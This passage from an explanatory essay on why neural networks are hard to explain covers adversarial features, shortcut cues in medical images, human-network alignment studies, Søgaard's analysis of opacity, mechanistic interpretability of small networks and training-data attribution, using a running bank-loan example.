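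To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered images imperceptibly until an existing network classified each one as a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. For example, an image that still looked like a dog was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It did well, although everything a person could see in its training images supported the wrong answers. The faint alterations must have carried information that also holds for real cats.

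In a companion experiment, they removed non-robust features by making images that kept only what an attack-resistant network responded to. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was much harder to fool. They also concluded that if a method forces its explanations of an ordinary network to look sensible to people, it hides some of the patterns the network uses, so engineers have to change how they train the network to get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful.

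Later work has qualified the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything except training on labelled images. They trained networks using three methods that do not need labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with normal images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, robust features kept at least 79 per cent of normal performance under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training, rather than real features of the world.

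This result weakens the idea that networks have discovered deep facts about cats that people overlook. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why a particular classifier gave its answer, because a classifier can rely on a shortcut as heavily as on anything else.

Two other papers suggest that adversarial examples have several causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of what looks like noise would make sense to people once it was traced to its source. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that change useful features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs, and their main experiment requires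 only that some adversarial examples carry useful information.

### Signals people see and ignore

In other cases people can see the signal but don't think it matters. Radiologists know whether a technician took a chest x-ray from the front or the back, but they would not treat this as a clue to the patient's race. According to a study by William Lotter that Sutariya and Petersen cite, technical settings like this contribute a lot to race prediction.

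Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, searched for more such clues. They trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest x-rays and kept the images it confidently classified as White or Asian. A second system, made of language and vision models, proposed differences between the two groups and scored each proposal against all the images. Many of the top differences concerned medical equipment. In the White group, for example, ports for delivering drugs more often ended where a large vein meets the heart, and breathing tubes more often ended about 3.5 centimetres above the point where the windpipe divides. Shen and colleagues attribute this to hospital practice, not anatomy.

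This evidence is only suggestive. On a test with known answers, the system's top proposal was right 47 per cent of the time. Also, the classifier may not use every difference between two groups of images. To establish that it uses the tubes, someone would have to edit them out of the images and see whether the predictions change.

If the classifier does use the tubes, the remedy is simpler than for the grey levels, because a radiologist who hears "the position of the breathing tube" can find the tube in the image and judge whether it should count. People often ignore such signals for good reasons. A tube's position may indicate which hospital treated the patient, and the pattern may disappear when the hospital changes its procedures. The officer at the bank may ignore the hour on the form for a similar reason, or may never have thought about it.

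### The same signals with different weights

People and models can also use the same facts but weigh them differently. In one case from *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of AI models that answer medical questions about images, a model correctly diagnosed a rare tumour from a scan that showed scattered nodules in the lungs and signs of disease in the liver. When the auditors added a sentence saying that the patient identified as Black, the model changed its diagnosis to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and gave race as one of its reasons. A doctor might also consider race when estimating how likely sarcoidosis is, but the auditors object that a single sentence about identity outweighed the evidence in the image. This one case does not show how often models do this.

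*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares how much weight people and networks give to different kinds of information. It uses an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The 4.7 million human judgements, covering 1,854 objects, came from an existing collection.

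The network in the study, VGG-16, classifies images and cannot be instructed to pick the odd one out, so the researchers derived its choices from its internal values. For each picture, they recorded the 4,096 values in the last layer before the output. They measured the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their matching values and adding up the products. In each set of three pictures, the one outside the most similar pair was the odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets, drawn from 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

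They then looked for a short list of dimensions that would predict the choices. Each object received a score of zero or more on each dimension, and most scores were zero. The procedure started with 150 dimensions and discarded those on which hardly any objects scored above zero, leaving 68 for people and 70 for the network.

People and a network can use the same information but weight it differently, and so make different choices. In an invented example, both use two dimensions, "animal" and "green", to pick the odd one out of a lizard, a dog and a lettuce. Suppose that for people the lizard scores 3 on animal and 1 on green, the dog 3 and 0, and the lettuce 0 and 1. Multiplying two items' scores on each dimension and adding the products gives their similarity, which is 9 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and lettuce, and 0 for dog and lettuce, so people pick the lettuce. Suppose the network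 gives the lizard 1 and 3, the dog 1 and 0, and the lettuce 0 and 3. The similarity is then 1 for lizard and dog, 9 for lizard and lettuce, and still 0 for dog and lettuce, so the network picks the dog.

Mahner and colleagues had two raters judge whether each dimension was mainly semantic (about what kind of thing an object is), mainly visual, a mixture or unclear. The raters did not know which dimensions came from people. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were much more often visual, such as "round", "green" or "stringy", or a mixture. Mahner and colleagues call this a visual bias, and an independent check based on the meanings of the objects' names gave a similar pattern.

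The overall similarity structures of people and the network correlated at 0.55, but the most closely matched dimensions were less alike than their labels suggested. The network's nearest equivalent to the human "animal" dimension gave high scores to cages and wire mesh and very low scores to some animals. Even when people and the network made the same choice, different dimensions often led to it. A user who was told that the network had grouped two pictures "because both show animals" would get a plausible explanation that might be false.

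VGG-16 dates from 2014, so later networks may not share its weaknesses. In the 2024 preprint of the same work, the researchers also checked four other networks, none of them recent: ResNet-50, DenseNet, CLIP and a version of ResNet-50 trained by a method called Barlow Twins. All four showed the visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from images paired with written descriptions. The evidence about people is also limited, because judging similarity is not the same task as recognising an object. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may recognise objects in a more visual way.

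Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for some dimensions in a larger study, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People could make sense of nearly all the dimensions that recurred most, and 80 per cent of these concerned meaning at least in part. Raters saw no clear semantic or visual pattern in 78 per cent of the dimensions most specific to one model.

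Dimensions that people cannot interpret can still matter to a model. Within a typical model, how widely a dimension was shared had almost no relation to how much it contributed to the model's overall similarity structure. Someone who described a network using only its interpretable dimensions would therefore leave out much of what it uses to tell objects apart.

### Training a network on human judgements

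If the problem is one of weights, engineers may be able to adjust them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They applied a linear transformation to the internal values of a large vision model, fitted to match people's odd-one-out choices. The resulting "teacher" model agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of choices it had not seen. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and no model could be expected to exceed about 67 because people disagree among themselves. The researchers then had the teacher judge many new images and trained other networks to imitate it.

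To test these networks, the researchers collected new human judgements on three kinds of sets, each containing three objects. Some sets contained very different things, such as a dog, a fish and a chair. Others contained objects from one category, and the rest contained two objects from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of choices on which the networks matched the majority of people, with the range across networks.

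| Choice | Before training | After training | Level of agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The networks improved most on broad categories, where some had done little better than guessing. A network can score above the level of agreement among people because it only has to match the majority, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. After training, they tended to be less certain about the choices that took people longer, a relation that had been almost absent for broad categories.

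One network originally represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After retraining, it represented them as more similar to other animals. Retraining made the networks' representations slightly more like people's, and most of the networks also became better at ordinary tasks, such as learning a new category from a single labelled image.

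A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the values a network already computes, but it cannot add information about the image that those values lack. Since the teacher succeeded using one, the original model must already have contained much of the information it needed to sort objects as people do, but given it too little weight. The barrier therefore looks practical for this kind of difference.

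That conclusion has two limits. The retrained networks may match people's choices without using the same information, since Mahner and colleagues found identical choices with different causes. Retraining also produces a new network, whose agreement with people does not explain the old network's predictions.

### Knowledge from outside the data

People often interpret a fact using knowledge that nobody recorded. A loan officer may know that an applicant missed a payment in March because a flood closed the town's main employer for six weeks. A network assessing the same applicant has only a 1 in the column for missed payments, so reading its parameters more closely will not reveal the flood. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a drug port in a chest x-ray knows that a doctor put it there to treat an illness. A classifier trained only on images and labels was never given that information, although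 it may learn that ports and certain labels occur together.

This limitation is severe for models with narrow training. It probably affects large general models far less, because they have learned from much of what people have written. But broad training does not by itself make a model's judgements match people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older Google models that process both text and images, on their odd-one-out choices. The Gemini models matched people about as well as the better vision networks did before retraining, or slightly better, but clearly less well than the retrained networks.

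A model can also miss something in an image. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people classify more accurately. Retraining on human judgements improved every network's accuracy on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. People seem to use something in these images that the networks miss or give too little weight. In the x-ray studies, by contrast, the network detects something that no radiologist can see.

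### Rules people can read but not make sense of

These differences can leave people with an accurate but unsatisfying explanation. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas described this problem in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model *inscrutable* if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them even with full access, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but cannot see why the relationships in them should hold.

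Suppose the bank replaces its network with a points system and refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. One rule adds 6 points if the applicant submitted the form between two and five in the morning. An applicant with 46 points for income and debts who submitted the form at 3.10 scores 52. The bank can explain the refusal completely in one sentence, and the applicant can check the sum. If the applicant had sent the form at noon with the same finances, the bank would have approved the loan. The rule is not at all inscrutable, but it is nonintuitive. The applicant will probably ask what the time of day has to do with repaying a loan, and the points system doesn't include a reason.

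A different system that uses only missed payments, income and debts could be inscrutable without being nonintuitive. A missed payment might add 9 points, but only 4 if the applicant's income has risen since, or 7 if debts have risen too, and so on through forty conditions that modify each other. It is clear why a lender would care about each of these facts, but nobody can work out from the rules how they combine for a given person.

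Simplifying the forty conditions would make the second system easier to understand, but the rule about the form is already as simple as it can be. To understand why that rule predicts default, the bank has to study applicants rather than the model. People who apply at night may be desperate for money, or they may work night shifts in jobs with unstable hours. The bank could record who works shifts and check whether the hour still predicts default among people with similar jobs. If it does not, the hour was a proxy for the kind of job. This kind of nonintuitiveness is practical rather than inherent, although the research may be expensive.

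Both stories about night-time applicants are plausible, so an applicant who hears either one may feel that the rule makes sense even if the story is false. Selbst and Barocas warn against using intuition as the only test of a model, partly because one reason to use machine learning is to find relationships that people would not have guessed. Like Kroll, they recommend that developers document how they built a model and why, but such records would help the refused applicant only if somebody had investigated why the hour matters.

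### Whether people know what they used

So far the comparison has assumed that people know what information they use. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when they asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

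Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and rely instead on shared ideas about what would be a sensible reason, such as the quality of the knitting. In support, they found that people's accounts of their own behaviour tended to match the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. People can still give correct reasons, but mainly when the true cause is also plausible.

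Shoppers may have been trying to report how the pairs felt, not what caused the feeling. If the last pair they handled did feel best to them, they were right about their reason but didn't know that position had influenced it. This possibility narrows the conclusion, but the remaining ignorance is the kind that worries people about networks. If a loan officer refuses applicants more often late in the afternoon and sincerely cites their debts, that explanation leaves out something that changed the outcome.

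Søgaard's distinction between prediction opacity and learning opacity can apply to people as well. A doctor who diagnoses sarcoidosis may be unable to list everything in the scan that affected the judgement, and has even less idea which of thousands of past patients shaped the habit of looking for it. Neither the doctor nor the patient can examine the neurons involved. Patients nevertheless accept the diagnosis, partly because the doctor can give reasons that other doctors can check against the scan. That check can show that the reasons support the diagnosis, but not that they caused it. (Language models' accounts of themselves have the same weakness.)

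### A double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it may be unfair to demand more transparency of machines than of people, given how opaque human reasoning is. They suspect that people expect too much of algorithms because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When officials or doctors justify a decision, they mention beliefs, aims and relevant facts, not the workings of their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should have to provide an explanation at the same level. On their view, "the repayments would take too much of your income" could be enough for a refused loan applicant, and a description of the network's layers would be no better.

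Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people, and discuss automated transport as one setting where this matters.

The evidence on what networks use gives some support to a higher standard. A short human explanation works because the listener can fill in the rest. If an officer says that an applicant's debts are too high, the applicant can assume that the officer did not also count the hour on the form or a faint pattern in the other nineteen facts. The assumption may be wrong, as the stockings show, but it is a reasonable start because people share senses, concepts and much background knowledge. The same words can create false confidence when they describe a network's decision. The network's closest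 match for "animal" may include cages, and its match for "debts too high" may be just as far from what the applicant has in mind.

Another reason is scale. An odd pattern in one network affects every applicant at the bank, whereas a loan officer's odd habit affects only the applicants that officer sees, and a colleague may decide differently.

Zerilli and colleagues can still point out that if a higher standard makes the bank give up an accurate network because nobody can explain it fully, its decisions go back to officers whose reasons may be less accurate and no easier to verify. But a higher standard need not mean more technical detail, which they rightly say often does not help the person who asked. The bank can test a short explanation overnight by rerunning its network on thousands of past applications with one fact changed. It cannot do the same with an officer, who gets tired, remembers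 the earlier version of an application and may guess what the test is for. So it is reasonable to expect the bank to check its network's short explanations against the network's behaviour, even though nobody could hold its officers to that.

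## Which properties of a network make it hard to follow

The bank's network would be hard to follow even if all twenty of its inputs were facts that loan officers use. Unlike the three-line loan rule, it is large, it works with continuous values, and its output does not change in proportion to its inputs. It also passes information through units that nobody has named, and it learned from its data a little at a time. Various authors have blamed each of these properties for opacity. Engineers need to know which properties are responsible, because removing a harmless one would leave the network as opaque as before.

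### Adding one property at a time

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, proposed adding a single property to a model that everyone considers transparent and seeing whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing properties from a neural network would be less informative, because a network with two sources of opacity stays opaque when it loses one of them.

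One of Søgaard's transparent models is a small decision tree that sorts coloured objects:

- If the object is red, output 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box.
- If the object is blue, output 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box.

The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies frequencies. Suppose 60 per cent of the bank's past defaulters had missed a payment and 50 per cent rented their homes, compared with 10 per cent and 25 per cent of those who repaid. For a renter who has missed a payment, the model computes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for default and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for repayment. If default and repayment were equally common overall, the chance of default is 0.3 / 0.325, or about 92 per cent.

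This model already uses continuous values, and people can still follow it, so continuity is not sufficient for opacity. Nor is nonlinearity. In a linear model, a given change in one input always has the same effect, whatever the other inputs are. The decision tree is not linear, since being a cylinder raises the output for red objects and lowers it for blue ones, but it is perfectly clear. Søgaard also gives a function with two thresholds, like those in a tax system:

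1. If *x* is more than 30, let *f* = 3*x* + 4. Otherwise let *f* = *x*.
2. If *f* is more than 15, output 4*f* + 3. Otherwise output *x*.

| Range of *x* | Example | *f* | Output | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | *x* |
| Above 15, up to 30 | 20 | 20 | 83 | 4*x* + 3 |
| Above 30 | 40 | 124 | 499 | 12*x* + 19 |

Hidden variables without a fixed meaning may be a bigger obstacle to following a network. Søgaard replies that people combine variables all the time. For example, mass is volume times density, and a decision tree with a condition about mass is no harder to follow than one without. This is his least convincing argument, because physicists already have a word for mass, but nobody has one for what a typical unit in the loan network computes.

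Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for prediction opacity. Suppose a naive Bayes model sorts film reviews, and a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones. A person can understand that the four positive words outweighed the two negative ones. As reviews get longer, they eventually contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in mind. The model treats each word separately, but Søgaard argues that going through them one by one works only when a few words settle the matter, and often they do not. Size is not sufficient for learning opacity, because each number in even a huge naive Bayes model is a frequency that people can recompute from the data.

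The important property for learning opacity is that training depends on the order of the examples. For example, suppose a perceptron, one of the simplest networks, has two inputs that measure how far an applicant's missed payments and debts are above average. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and predicts that the applicant will default if the total is above zero. Both weights start at 0. Whenever the perceptron fails to predict a default, training adds that borrower's two values to the weights.

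Two past borrowers, Anna with values 2 and 1 and Ben with values 1 and 2, both defaulted. If training starts with Anna's record, the weights become 2 and 1. These weights give Ben a total of 2 + 2 = 4, which correctly predicts default, so training stops. If training starts with Ben's record, the weights become 1 and 2. For a new applicant with values 1 and −1, the Anna-first model gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1 and predicts default. The Ben-first model gives 1 − 2 = −1 and predicts repayment.

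Anyone can follow either prediction, but nobody can work out from the two records alone why one weight is larger. Learning in small steps does not cause this difficulty unless the order of the examples also affects the result. An algorithm called ID5R, for example, builds a decision tree one example at a time but always arrives at the same tree, whatever their order.

| Property | Sufficient for prediction opacity? | Sufficient for learning opacity? |
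|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Hidden variables without fixed meaning | No | No |
| Training that depends on the order of the data | No | Yes |

### Whether size explains everything

Søgaard also proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model has opaque predictions. He found no counterexample in the literature, but he explains apparent ones by their size. He grants that a long chain of thresholds is hard to follow, and that a hidden variable combining many inputs can be hard to understand, but he attributes this to the length of the chain and the number of inputs. Evidence could refute the hypothesis if "small" means having few parameters, but if it just means simple enough to follow, the hypothesis is true by definition.

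The number of parameters can be a poor guide, in either direction, to how hard a model is to follow. A balanced decision tree with a million end points needs only about twenty yes-or-no questions to classify an applicant, because each question halves the remaining possibilities. Nobody could survey the whole tree, but a refused applicant could check all twenty answers. Søgaard defines opacity by whether experts can say why a model makes its predictions in general, so this tree counts as opaque under his definition even though each individual prediction is clear.

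Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, therefore counted the operations a model performs on one input. In their example decision tree, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, and then what it would be after a slight change to the input. As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and they failed on the largest networks. This supports Søgaard's view that size matters, although for those networks the effect of size cannot be separated from that of model type. The study also tested whether people could follow the steps, not whether they understood the reason for the result.

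A model can also be hard to understand because its inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of others. For example, two loan models might have 32 parameters each. One adds up 32 separate scores, so a missed payment always adds 9 points. The other uses only five yes-or-no facts but has a separate decision for each of their 32 combinations. If those decisions follow no pattern, the effect of a missed payment depends on the other four facts, which can combine in 16 ways.

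People struggle with such interactions even when few variables are involved. The psychology experiment *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than guessing on a five-way interaction. This looks like an inherent limit of human cognition, at least for people reading graphs without help. But people can understand an interaction among more variables if it follows a simple pattern. For example, if the second loan model predicts default whenever an odd number of the five facts are true, all five interact, but that one rule describes the whole model.

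Interactions may also be what the philosopher John Zerilli has in mind when he blames nonlinearity. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three kinds of access to a model:

- A model is tractable if it consists of definite steps that a machine can compute, as all of them do.
- It is intelligible if an expert can inspect it piece by piece.
- It is fathomable if a person can take in the whole model at once.

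Zerilli thinks a linear model stays intelligible however large it becomes, while deep networks are merely tractable, because nobody can "disentangle the multifarious effects" of interacting inputs. Søgaard objects that a nonlinear rule can be obvious, such as labelling a prediction "confident" if its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Zerilli also counts long rule lists and random forests (large collections of decision trees) as intelligible, which supports the objection because neither is linear. In all the intelligible models, a person can examine one rule or one tree without keeping all the others in mind.

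### Large networks that people worked out

If size were sufficient for opacity, nobody could explain a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, appear to have done so. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify a network's internal parts and the computation they perform. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 20 is 7. The network has about 226,000 parameters, eighteen times as many as the loan network. They found that it adds *a* and *b* as follows:

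1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. This is exactly 1 when *c* is correct.

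With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, each with different near misses, so only the correct answer scores well on all of them. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Their formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, so a few sentences can describe most of what its 226,000 numbers do.

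Multiplication on the same clock seemed much less orderly. Researchers looked for a few important frequencies but found all of them, which suggested a more complicated method. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network of the same design, then wrote each number as a power of 3 and used the exponent as its new label. On this clock, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their labels are 2 and 3. Their product, 243, comes to 17 after subtracting 113 twice, and 17 is 3⁵. Multiplying the numbers is the same as adding their labels, 2 + 3 = 5, so the network can reuse the method for addition. With the numbers in the new order, 496 of the 512 units in one layer responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

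The parameters were the same in both analyses, so this opacity was practical and came from the researchers' choice of description. Specialists at first missed what the hidden variables in Nguyen's network meant, even though mathematicians have known that meaning for centuries. Søgaard's example of mass leaves out this possibility.

Researchers also kept disagreeing about the addition network after Nanda and colleagues had described it as fully reverse engineered. Some later found networks that seemed to average the two positions on the circle (the "Pizza" method) instead of adding the angles (the "Clock" method). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then found in *On the geometry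 and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network also represent the numbers in equivalent ways. McCracken and colleagues also calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, so the explanation grows far more slowly than the problem.

As in the particle-physics experiments, researchers already understood the subject and had some idea what to look for, an advantage the bank lacks.

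### A small network that resisted

In early 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to people who hope to understand large networks completely. ARC spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a set of hidden values after each one.

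| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 per cent | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 per cent | Not fully understood |

A reader can follow the smallest network by checking every case, because its inputs fall into a few regions and the network is linear within each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the computation, so this approach soon becomes infeasible. Søgaard's function with two thresholds had only three ranges to check, but a long chain of such steps can have far more cases than parameters.

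ARC found some structure in the network with 432 parameters. One hidden value is roughly the largest number before the most recent one, and another is the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that earlier maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, these values would be about 3 and 2. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 hidden units in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to anything in the hand-built one. Other people have since described more of the trained network, so the barrier may turn out to be practical.

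ARC also has an unusually strict standard for understanding. A researcher must be able to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, at least as efficiently as by testing it on random sequences. ARC says the field is not close to fully understanding such models by this standard, including those in the work on clock addition. The network with 226,000 parameters is therefore not fully understood either, any more than the one with 432. Still, Nanda and colleagues could explain how their network gets from 100 and 20 to 7, while ARC could not give even that kind of explanation for most of the units in the smaller network.

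The 432 parameters would fill about a fifth of a page. Søgaard could reply, plausibly, that this many densely connected numbers is already too large for a human mind. But then "large" covers nearly every useful model, including the addition network that people have explained, and the label no longer helps much to identify which models people can understand.

How much a description of a network's computation can be shortened seems a better guide to how hard the network is to follow than its number of parameters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that such a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and applied them to networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs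 seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked. The main obstacle to short proofs was that small errors accumulated and had no structure that a proof could exploit.

In the extreme case, a network is a set of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", a phrase Zerilli quotes from the psychologist David Marr. Such a network would be opaque whenever it was too large for a person to work through directly. Nobody has shown that the 432-parameter network is like this.

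### How training produces the parameters

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope. A network with two weights is enough to show why the results are hard to foresee. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and is trained to output 1 for an input of 1. The loss is (*ab* − 1)², so the slope is 2(*ab* − 1)*b* for *a* and 2(*ab* − 1)*a* for *b*.

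If *a* starts at 2 and *b* at 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1, their product is 0.2, which is too low. The slopes are −0.16 and −3.2, so *a* rises to 2.016 and *b* to 0.42. The error is the same for both, but *b* moves twenty times as far because *a* is twenty times as large as *b*. After a few more steps, the weights settle near 2.03 and 0.49. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. If both weights start at 0, both slopes are 0 and the network never learns.

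Stein and Raidl compare training to natural complex systems, such as predator and prey populations, and identify three features that make it hard to understand. One is feedback, in which each weight affects the slopes of the others, and changes in the others affect its own next step. They suggest this may be why researchers have no usable formula for how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers instead have to generalise from experiments, which can favour the result people hoped for or produce findings that others cannot reproduce.

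Another feature that makes a network hard to follow is its sensitivity to the starting weights. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task with one distribution of random starting weights but failed with another that differed in a single setting. In a second study, the choice of starting weights changed the error rate on new examples by as much as 12 percentage points. The last feature is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. Researchers trained one network to classify shapes, first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on more varied shapes, and its later performance depended on when they switched.

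Researchers can have the algorithm, the data, the settings and the code and still lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee roughly what a change will do without running the training. Søgaard puts more weight on lost records, because the order of the training examples is often random and nobody records it. Recording it would solve the puzzle of Anna and Ben. For the loan network, a full record of 10,000 training steps would contain 123 million values and fill about 61,500 pages, so size also contributes to learning opacity.

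Stein and Raidl suggest that some learning opacity may be irreducible, pointing to feedback and sensitivity. They suspect that reducing opacity, except by building interpretable algorithms from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

One of their own examples shows the gap in this argument. The process starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. After ten steps, a start of 0.51 leads to 0.530, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. The process is extremely sensitive to its starting value even though mathematicians understand it completely. If *x* is the squared sine of an angle, each step doubles the angle. The two starting angles differ by about 0.57 degrees, and ten doublings turn that into 587 degrees, more than one and a half full turns.

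No such formula exists for training realistic networks, but researchers have made progress at a coarser level. Stein and Raidl list grokking among the surprising phenomena of training. A network that groks first memorises its training examples, then much later, and quite suddenly, starts getting new ones right. Nanda and colleagues could track this process throughout training because they knew which five frequencies their finished network relied on. They found that the network's method for addition had developed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when a standard pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers.

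Nguyen similarly found that networks with different starting weights settled on different frequencies, but about 80 per cent learned the same method. For these simple tasks, chance determines many of the details but much less of the overall method. Learning opacity might therefore persist for individual weights in large networks even as researchers come to understand the patterns they care about most.

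### What one prediction owes to its training

A refused applicant may not need to know any of this. Søgaard compares two ways a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of past cancer patients. An explanation based on a network's final parameters is like pointing to the patch, and one based on its training data is like citing past patients.

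In the Anna-first model, the new applicant's total is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which is above zero, so the model predicts default. This explanation is complete without any reference to Anna. Someone who knew the two weights but not how they were learned could give it, and could add that the applicant would have passed with an average number of missed payments. Learning opacity therefore doesn't prevent anyone from explaining this prediction.

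*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* suggests that the opacity of trained networks comes partly from the semi-random way training sets their weights. Søgaard has an argument against this. Because starting weights are random, there is a tiny chance that an untrained network starts with exactly the weights that another network reached after thousands of training steps. The two networks would be identical, and so equally hard to follow, even though one was never trained. Training history can still give researchers clues about what to look for in a network.

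But the applicant might ask why missed payments count twice as much as debts. The reason is that the bank happened to process Anna's record before Ben's, and the applicant could reasonably object to that. Anna's record might also be wrong. If she never defaulted and a clerk mixed up two files, the bank refused the applicant because of a clerical error, even though the explanation based on the weights is still accurate.

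Training-data attribution is meant to answer such questions by estimating how a prediction would change without a particular training example. Training without Anna's record would give weights of 1 and 2, and the bank would approve the loan, while training without Ben's would change nothing. In the Ben-first model, Ben's record decides the outcome and Anna's makes no difference.

An exact answer takes a long time to compute for a real network. If the bank has 100,000 past loans and each training run takes a minute, removing them one at a time would take 69 days. Even then, it could miss influential records, because when two are nearly identical, removing either one may change nothing even though removing both would change the prediction. Researchers therefore estimate influence without retraining, but Søgaard considers the results generally unreliable. Two networks trained on the same data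 from different starting weights respond to different examples, so a list of influential loans holds only for one training run. Koh and Liang's experiment with one slightly altered training image shows how much a single example can matter. Stein and Raidl argue that nobody could have foreseen the effect by looking at the image, which leaves open whether someone could have calculated it.

The bank can check whether chance affected the refusal without tracing any examples. It can train the network twenty times, with different starting weights and the data in a different order each time, and run the refused application through all twenty versions. If every version refuses it, random differences in training probably did not decide the outcome. If only eleven do, the applicant was refused partly by chance, and no explanation based on the parameters of the one network the bank uses would reveal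 that.

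## Mathematical limits on short, faithful explanations

Chance may influence training, but the finished network applies a fixed rule, which the bank might hope to write down. Suppose the bank replaces its twenty facts about each applicant with twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each set, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules.

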